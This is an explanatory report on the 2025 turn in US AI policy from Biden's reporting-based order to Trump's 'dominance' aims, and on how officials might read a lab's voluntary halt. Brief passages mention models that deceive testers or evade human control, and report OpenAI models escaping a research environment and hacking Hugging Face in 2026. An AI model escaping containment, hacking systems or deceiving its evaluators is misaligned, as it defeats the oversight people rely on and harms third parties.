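# The 2025 turn in US federal AI policy from safety to dominance, and how it reads a company's voluntary halt

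## Federal AI policy before January 2025

In January 2025 the United States government changed the stated purpose of its policy on artificial intelligence. Under President Joe Biden, federal agencies had worked on testing the most powerful AI systems and on making companies report what they were building. This policy demanded less of companies than its opponents suggested. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and within the week he had made "global AI dominance" the national aim. The change is relevant to how officials view an AI company that stops training or releasing a model when nobody has told it to, which became a practical question in 2026.

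### Frontier models and the fears about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write essays, fix computer code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as reading postcodes or playing chess. The companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, or labs for short.

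A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so people in the field measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). They often use this count as a proxy for capability, which has no agreed scale. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute at its release. The compute needed to rank in the top five rises as training runs get bigger, so a model does not stay at the frontier for long.

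Two fears about such models had reached Washington by 2023. The first was misuse, where a person with bad intentions gets expert help from a model, for instance in making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. The second was loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Developers shape that behaviour by rewarding good outputs rather than programming it directly, and a model can learn to produce those outputs without acquiring the aims its trainers had in mind. A capable enough model might hide the difference during testing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

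Five months later, both fears appeared in a presidential order. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly useful model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such a risk are making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

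### What a voluntary halt is

A voluntary halt is a developer's decision to stop or delay training or releasing a model when no authority has ordered it to. Stopping a training run prevents the more capable model from being created, while withholding a release leaves a finished model on the company's own machines, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. For example, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Pacing is a milder step in which a developer deliberately slows frontier development, alone or with rivals.

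AI developers promised to halt under certain conditions well before any of them had much reason to. They did so in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In its September 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. OpenAI's December 2023 framework graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies told governments that they would each define a level of intolerable risk in advance, and would not develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below it.

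These commitments were real, but the company wrote the conditions, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the document. No federal statute required the promise. An outsider also has trouble telling why a company has halted. A lab that delays a model because it failed a safety test looks much like a lab whose product is disappointing, whose chips are late, or whose executives want rules that burden their competitors.

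### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Most of it consists of homework for federal agencies. The part that reached frontier developers directly is section 4.2, under which the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. A company had to tell the government about three things:

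- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them (anyone with a copy of the weights has the model);
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity as well.

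The test results that companies had to report were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any relevant testing it "has conducted". Read literally, a company that had run no tests had nothing to report under this requirement.

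Congress had passed no AI law that would support such demands, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president require firms to provide information and prioritize government orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) traces section 4.2 of the order "most likely" to Title VII of the act, which covers the collection of information. Commerce used the power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would replace the one-off survey with quarterly reports.

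The choice of statute had a side effect. A power over defence supply needs a defence-supply reason, and the bureau duly gave one. Makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already depend on AI models, it argued, so the government must know who is building the strongest models, whether they are reliable and secure, and whether it should act to "stimulate development" of more. Even under Biden, then, the legal case for watching frontier developers treated their models partly as something the country needed a supply of. An official who took that reasoning at its word could have seen a halt as a shortage. (This is an inference from the legal argument. The bureau did not discuss halts.)

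#### What the thresholds caught

The Commerce Department was to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, from July 2024, shows where the general line fell. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (that is, per weight) per token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

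$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That figure matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and is 38 percent of the threshold, so one of the largest models of its year fell below it. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did cross it. Epoch AI estimates that it was the first model in the group's data to pass $10^{26}$. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

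The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of $10^{20}$ operations per second in a single data centre with very fast internal networking. A cluster at that limit would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform $10^{26}$ operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

Compute is a crude proxy for danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it mainly as a first filter, since better data and more efficient algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate of two public models above $10^{26}$ in April 2025 and projects between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Commerce had the authority to change the threshold, but it is unclear whether it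 would have done so fast enough.

#### What agencies had to do, and what nobody could do

The rest of the order was broad. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had to build tools to check whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Other sections dealt with visas for AI specialists, the labelling of AI-generated content, workers' interests and civil rights. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guardrails for the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to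 AI in health programmes.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to get a licence or any other approval before training or releasing a model, and it gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid either. A developer with alarming test results had only to report them. Biden did ask the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that might help with weapons.

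So a halt in 2024 would have been entirely the company's decision. Under the bureau's draft rule, a developer with no large training run under way or planned would have emailed the government each quarter to confirm this, and could have stopped after seven such emails in a row.

### The AI Safety Institute

Somebody had to do the technical work, and after the order the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST to do it. Its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. (The next administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.)

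On 29 August 2024 AISI announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

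*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. AISI could examine a model before its public release and tell the developer what was wrong with it, but it could not delay the release. A lab considering whether to hold back a model voluntarily could now get a second opinion from government scientists, though it still had to decide for itself.

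### Orders, statutes and state laws

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, but any later president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example: in 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell workers that they need not join a union, and Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed the previous president's position. An executive order cannot override or repeal a statute, which is a law passed by Congress. Federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state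 law, from implied preemption, where Congress's intent to displace it is implicit in the federal law's structure and purpose. A president generally cannot preempt state law by order alone, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Order 14110 therefore left the states free to write AI laws, and the next president could revoke it like any other order.

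### The case against the order and the case for it

On 8 July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) promised in its election platform to repeal the order, calling it "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". The last charge presumably refers to the order's prominent passages on equity and civil rights, which have little to do with frontier models. The party proposed "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead, but gave no further detail.

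Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen objected to government scrutiny of the largest models and worried that America would "hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead. (Fortune gives the threshold for scrutiny as a number of calculations per second, but for models it was a total, and only the threshold for computing clusters was a rate.) JD Vance, then a senator and Trump's running mate, accepted that some uses of AI do harm, but told a Senate hearing that overregulation could "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". This is the theory of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. On this theory, a big lab's warnings about its own technology are a reason to suspect the lab, so the theory matters a good deal for how officials read a company's voluntary halt.

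Critics also objected to the procedure. Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that by acting alone he had politicised the subject and derailed bipartisan momentum for legislation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the use of a Cold War defence law to impose testing and reporting on AI companies. Some experts, however, complained that the order did not go far enough, according to Government Technology's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader*.

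The order's defenders argued that safety and progress were compatible. Vice President Kamala Harris called it a "false choice" to say government must either protect the public or advance innovation. She also raised harms short of catastrophe, such as a patient losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, said safety was essential to innovation.

The estimated reporting burden supported the rule's defenders. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, all of them rich, exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the rule would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Paperwork on that scale seems unlikely to hamstring a company that can afford a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. An opponent could fairly reply that the objection was to what would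 follow the paperwork, since a government that collects test results will eventually want to act on them, and many more models would have crossed the thresholds within a few years.

Thierer's complaint has held up better than Andreessen's. Congress never wrote the reporting duty into a statute, so a new president was able to end it with only a signature.

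## The revocation of the Biden order in January 2025

Trump signed two orders affecting AI in his first week. Executive Order 14148, of 20 January 2025, revoked Biden's Order 14110. Executive Order 14179, of 23 January, set the aim of "global AI dominance" and started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. People often attribute the revocation to Order 14179, partly because of its wording.

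### The order of 20 January

Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revokes 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on Covid vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complains about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy but does not mention AI, so the order gives no specific reason for ending the federal reporting duty for frontier developers.

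The order also required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all federal actions taken under the listed orders and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". The national security adviser had 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda, which included one on AI from October 2024, and recommend which to rescind.

Trump himself later settled which order had done the revoking. In a White House letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, he reported that Order 14148 had revoked Order 14110. (He was reporting under the emergency-powers statutes, because Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. That emergency stayed in effect.)

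### Order 14179, clause by clause

Section 1 of the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the American lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It then states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", which causes confusion because no later clause revokes anything by name. Section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which had been revoked three days earlier. DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025) notes that the order does not specify which existing policies are barriers and leaves this to a review.

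Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The federal approach to AI since then has grown out of this sentence and is called the dominance policy in this report.

The order does not define dominance. It could mean having the most capable model, the largest share of the world market or the most computing power, and a halt at one lab might damage one of these without affecting the others. An official could defend a halt under section 2 by arguing that releasing a dangerous model would harm national security, but little in the text supports this argument. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

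Section 3 of Order 14179 borrows a general definition of AI from an existing statute. The order has no separate category for dual-use foundation models, which Biden's order had singled out for special treatment, so a frontier model has the same status under it as any other AI system.

Section 4 gives three White House officials 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan for achieving dominance. They are the president's assistant for science and technology, the national security adviser, and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a new post held by the investor David Sacks. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department had collected the developers' reports and housed AISI, is not among the named participants. Commerce would take part only if the science and security advisers considered it relevant.

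Section 5 sets out the review, which has four steps:

1. The same three officials look at every policy, regulation and other action that agencies took under Order 14110.
2. With the agencies, they identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of dominance.
3. Agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allows.
4. Where this cannot happen at once, agencies grant every exemption available in the meantime.

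The words "may be" set a low bar. The steps don't require anyone to consider what harm an action was preventing, or to publish the results. The legal proviso in step 3 does impose some limit, because an agency normally needs a new round of public notice and comment to repeal a finished regulation. Section 5 also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use of AI.

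### What happened to each part

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counts more than one hundred actions that agencies completed in the first year of Biden's order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that Trump's revocation voided the order but did not address these actions. Each action then depended on its own legal basis.

| Part of Biden's programme | Where it stood in January 2025 | What followed |
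|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers | One mandatory survey; a draft rule for quarterly reports | Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports; the draft rule stayed on Commerce's agenda |
| Model testing by AISI | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The revocation did not cancel them |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Budget office memo M-24-10 | Memo M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 |
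| Agencies' purchases of AI | Budget office memo M-24-18 | Memo M-25-22 replaced it in April 2025 |
| AI in national security | Memorandum of October 2024 | Not on the revocation list; subject to the national security adviser's review |
| Algorithms in health care | Final rules from the health department | The revocation did not repeal them |
| Advice on AI in workplaces, schools and housing | Published guidance | Agencies could withdraw it without a new rulemaking |

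Only the reporting duty had required frontier developers to do anything as developers. The AISI agreements were voluntary, and the memos bound agencies. A lab that sold to the government or to hospitals might have to follow other rules as a supplier, but those rules did not affect whether it could train or release a model.

Developers complied with the reporting duty. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said the survey would require companies to share information "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. In October 2024 the Department of Commerce confirmed that companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

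The draft rule would have made this routine, but the Biden administration left office without finishing it. The advocacy group ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* describes the rule as paused until the new administration had reviewed it. Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule at the "final rule stage", a few lines above an entry for rescinding Biden's rule on exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Entries can linger on such agendas, so this one probably reflects neglect more than a plan to revive the rule.

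Trump also left in place the underlying power to survey developers. The draft rule in the Federal Register cites the Defense Production Act, Biden's AI order, and Order 13603, the 2012 order that gave Commerce its powers under the act. Order 13603 is not among the 78 items that Trump revoked. Commerce no longer had an instruction to survey developers, but it could have sent them another survey in February 2025 on much the same legal basis as before. Critics had always disputed that use of the act.

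### The rewritten memos

The budget office issued its two new memos on 3 April 2025, ten days late. Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025), but they keep most of the guidance they replaced.

The Office of Management and Budget's memo on agencies' own use of AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps the yearly public inventories of how agencies use AI and the Chief AI Officers that Biden's memo had created. It also keeps safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment.

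Brookings compared the old and new memos and found the continuity "more striking than the change". The changes were modest. The new memo merges the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into one. Its list of presumed high-impact uses drops some earlier entries about election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. It also moves the deadline for agencies to comply from December 2024 to April 2026.

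One surviving rule requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly reduce the system's risks. The memo does not cover national security systems, and a Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Still, ten weeks into the dominance policy, the White House was telling agencies to switch off AI that they could not make safe. A developer that halts for the same reason applies a similar principle at an earlier stage, so officials who object to the developer's halt need a further reason, such as damage to the country's lead.

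The Office of Management and Budget's purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy American AI where they lawfully can and to avoid dependence on one vendor. Under the contracts, a vendor must get the agency's express permission before it uses government data that is not public to train AI it sells commercially. Agencies' contracting processes must also address how to keep the components needed to run a system available "for as long as it may be necessary". This passage is about intellectual property and was probably not written with safety halts in mind. But a developer that withdrew a model over a newly discovered danger could already have promised a federal customer continued access. The memo binds developers only through procurement rules and contracts, and this conflict would not arise for a lab that never released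 the model.

### Whether the old order held developers back

A White House fact sheet issued with Order 14179, as quoted by DLA Piper, said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency who supported the revocation, went further. He celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for, The Washington Times (2025) reported. "Decel" is short for decelerationist, someone who wants AI development to slow down. Biden's order required reporting but let every developer train and release whatever it liked, so someone who saw it as deceleration is unlikely to approve of an actual halt.

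Biden's order asked developers for little beyond information. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* and Frazier's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) both describe the developers' part of it as sharing or reporting information. Neither of Trump's orders gives an example of a model that a company delayed, shrank or abandoned because of these requirements, which is the evidence one would want to show that they were a barrier. The reporting duty also reached very few companies. In September 2024, Commerce thought that the duty's general compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

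The draft rule supports the critics somewhat better. After each notice of a large training run or cluster, Commerce would have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions had to cover certain topics but "may not be limited to" them, so a company could not know in advance how much it would have to disclose. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes even the original survey as giving the government access to key information about some of the most secret projects inside AI companies. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of such answers, but hackers could still steal them.

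So the claim seems weak as a description of 2024, and more reasonable as a worry about where quarterly questioning might lead. The administration's later conduct supports this reading. When it had to rewrite the rules for its own agencies, it kept most of them, though they had imposed real work on the agencies. It wrote no lighter reporting rule for developers to replace the draft. In January 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations had described a middle path in which the new administration would keep Biden's measures supporting American leadership and cut the reporting requirements. Those requirements were more or less all there was to cut for developers.

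### What the government stopped learning

Under the draft rule, a halt would have shown up in a lab's notices to Commerce. Suppose a lab planned in April to start a very large training run in September. Its 15 April notice would list the run, because each notice covered the following six months. Commerce would then ask about the lab's safety tests and security. If the lab called off the run in June, its 15 July notice would no longer list it.

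Commerce would then have had some evidence about the reason for a halt. Bad red-team results would support a lab's statement that it had stopped out of caution, and a report on its computing clusters might show that the chips were late. Neither would reveal that the model was a commercial disappointment, or that executives hoped to encourage rules that would hurt their rivals.

The notices would also have shown what other developers were doing, which is what a government pursuing dominance most needs to know when a lab halts. The halt sets the country back little if three American rivals have runs of the same size planned for the same months, but it may set the country back a lot if the halting lab is well ahead of the others. Biden's officials wanted to count developers and their plans partly to tell whether American industry was producing enough models, which is effectively a question about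 dominance.

The system would have had large gaps. A lab could have stopped for three weeks between two quarterly notices, and neither notice would have shown it. Companies would not have had to report withholding a finished model from release. The rule scheduled questions only after a company gave notice of large training runs or computing clusters, so a lab that stopped everything could have sent its quarterly "nothing to report" email without explaining why it had stopped.

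Even so, a quarterly record would have been better than what remained. By 2026 the answers to the 2024 survey were out of date. AISI could still learn something about new models from OpenAI and Anthropic under their voluntary agreements. Officials would generally hear of a halt at any other lab when the company announced it, and would have little to compare its explanation with.

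## Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, nineteen days after Trump signed Order 14179, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders and technology executives in Paris. The order had set dominance as the aim without mentioning risk. Vance could hardly avoid the subject, because governments had started the summit series to discuss the dangers of AI. He said that safety concerns still mattered and that governments should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules.

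### The summit and its declaration

France, the host, had already moved away from safety before Vance spoke. Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited it to 100 people. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies made their promises about intolerable risks. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

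The final declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. It calls for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, but places no duty on frontier developers. The signatories did "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits, which included the companies' promises to halt. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration", which Vance was worried about too.

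The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. Reuters reported that the US government did not immediately explain why. CSIS says that Washington reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the British refusal could signal a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. None of the reported American objections concerned frontier models, so the refusal reveals little about how Washington would view a halt, and the speech is better evidence.

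### The argument of the speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that conferences on new technology are often "too risk averse" and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Restricting AI now, he argued, would paralyse a promising technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents", the firms that already lead the market.

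He then listed four priorities:

1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner that other countries choose.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI should be free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs and make workers more productive.

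On his first point, Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He attributed the country's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and said the coming AI Action Plan would avoid an "overly precautionary" regime.

Vance presented foreign regulation as a threat to this lead and said America "cannot and will not accept" governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were Europe's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. He said smaller firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR or risked massive fines, and that some had blocked European users instead. This is the speech's only example of companies withholding a product, and Vance blamed the regulators for it.

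"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said; countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned against partnership with authoritarian states. He said some had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that a country that bought their cheap, subsidised technology was "chaining" itself to a master that would seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China, though Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to be referring to it.

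Vance made his promise to workers last. He said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that almost all of its most immediate uses would supplement people's work. Workers could therefore expect higher wages, he said, and would have "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions.

Most of this argument is about government regulation. A voluntary halt is a company's own decision, so the case against regulation gives officials no reason to object to it. If companies should be free to decide which risks to take, that presumably includes deciding to halt. Officials who object would have to rely on the other part of the speech, which describes AI as a race that America must keep winning.

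### What Vance conceded about safety

Near the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but were tools for "liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He argued that if countries treated AI as too dangerous and chose "to hold ourselves back", they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he added, but he said that "focus matters" and that the focus had to be on opportunity.

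The qualification leaves some room for a lab that halts for safety reasons, but Vance didn't say which safety concerns he would keep. He used the word "safety" five times in the speech, never to describe something that could go wrong with a model. He did acknowledge the danger of predators who target children online, an example he had also given at a Senate hearing in July 2024. He also acknowledged the danger of adversaries obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", and promised to prevent this by protecting American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

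A lab that stopped training because it could not protect its weights from foreign spies would therefore have a strong case on Vance's own terms, but a weaker one if it stopped because its model deceived its testers. The sword comparison covers misuse, where the danger depends on who holds the weapon, but not loss of control, since a sword has no behaviour of its own. In May 2025, as thezvi noted with pleasant surprise in *AI #117*, Vance talked about reading AI 2027, a scenario in which racing developers can lose control of their models.

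### Whom safety rules serve

Vance said that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation are often those who already have "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" calls for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Vance had made the same argument as a senator, before it became the US government's official position in Paris. At a 2024 hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-732*), he said that chief executives of large technology companies often came to talk about "terrible safety dangers" and to urge Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that a law made under such pressure would favour those companies over consumers.

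Vance only told governments to ask a question, but he gave them no way to answer it, and officials who already distrust a company can easily assume the answer. Almost any safety appeal from a leading lab then looks like self-interest, because the lab is an incumbent and rules against the danger it describes would burden its rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, Vance called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

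Vance's question also presents the two benefits as alternatives, when a rule can serve both the public and the company that asked for it. An airline with a good safety record might gain from strict inspections, and so would its passengers. Officials can use a company's motive to judge how far to trust its word, but they need other evidence to find out whether the danger is real. Some of that evidence had come from the reporting duty that Trump revoked three weeks before the speech.

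### When the suspicion is sound

The suspicion has a real basis, because complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A licence that costs $10 million to obtain would take 10 percent of yearly revenue from a firm that earns $100 million, but only 0.1 percent from one that earns $10 billion. The larger firm might gladly pay if the licence kept smaller rivals out.

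A witness named Reed, from the App Association, which represents small software businesses, made this case at the Senate hearing. Reed said that a licensing system favours companies with time and lawyers over those with the best technology, and that it typically leaves "three, four, maybe five competitors". (Reed's members would gain from lighter rules, so Vance's question applies to this testimony as well.)

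The argument is therefore stronger against a licence that every developer needs than against rules that apply only to the largest ones. Biden's reporting duty could not have done much to keep start-ups out, because they fell below its thresholds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used a similar defence. In a post described in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), he said that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. This answers the charge about small competitors but doesn't fully answer one about large competitors, since a rule could still hurt a rival that is just above the exemption and has less money than Anthropic. Kahn accepts that big firms find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them heavily.

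Vance's factual premise was also shaky. At the same summit, OpenAI head Sam Altman told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the…*). CSIS noted that none of the companies that had written safety frameworks after Seoul presented them at the event; they talked about innovation and launched products. The people pressing hardest for safety measures in Paris were mostly from civil society and academia.

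David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told senators in September 2024 that chief executives call for regulation in public while technology lobbyists try to block or weaken it, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. If so, officials are right to doubt what the executives say, but wrong to think that the companies are working to get strict rules passed.

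### What would count against it

A request for regulation is weak evidence of danger if a company would make it either way. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab has found a serious danger, and that the lab would ask for rules just as readily if it had found nothing. The request should leave the official's estimate at 20 percent. Now suppose the lab stops a valuable training run, and that it would be five times as likely to do this if the danger were real. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or about 56 percent. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any costly action that a company would rarely take without cause.)

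How much a halt proves therefore depends on what it costs and what the company could gain from it. If a halt costs $C$, and raises by $p$ the chance of favourable rules worth $G$, then a purely selfish company would halt when

$$p \times G > C$$

Kahn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, delaying it for two weeks would cost about $250 million. Rules worth 1 percent of revenue for five years would bring in $3.25 billion, so a cynical company would profit if the delay made those rules just 8 percentage points more likely. Losing customers to rivals could raise the cost considerably, and the calculation leaves this out. Still, an expensive halt does not rule out self-interest when the possible gain is this large.

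A voluntary halt is more credible if the company asks for nothing in return. Vance described an incumbent that comes "asking us for safety regulations", and a lab that stops its own work without lobbying for rules doesn't fit that description. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of a July 2026 appeal for slower development relied on much the same distinction when they complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

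In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training after its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI left runs idle while its rivals were free to continue, so the pause is hard to explain as a way of burdening competitors. OpenAI had a selfish reason to avoid a second break-in, but the public wanted to avoid one too.

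### How supporters and critics received the speech

Supporters liked that Vance rejected caution as a starting point. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises him for favouring "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be able to build new technology without first proving it safe. Its other main reason is that autocratic governments would fill the gap if heavy regulation weakened Western technology companies. The institute also recalls that groups at earlier summits had tried to slow or even pause AI development, and concludes that the US government "wants no part of those efforts". Vance never mentioned a pause, so the institute was already extending his remarks on regulation to cover slowing AI development.

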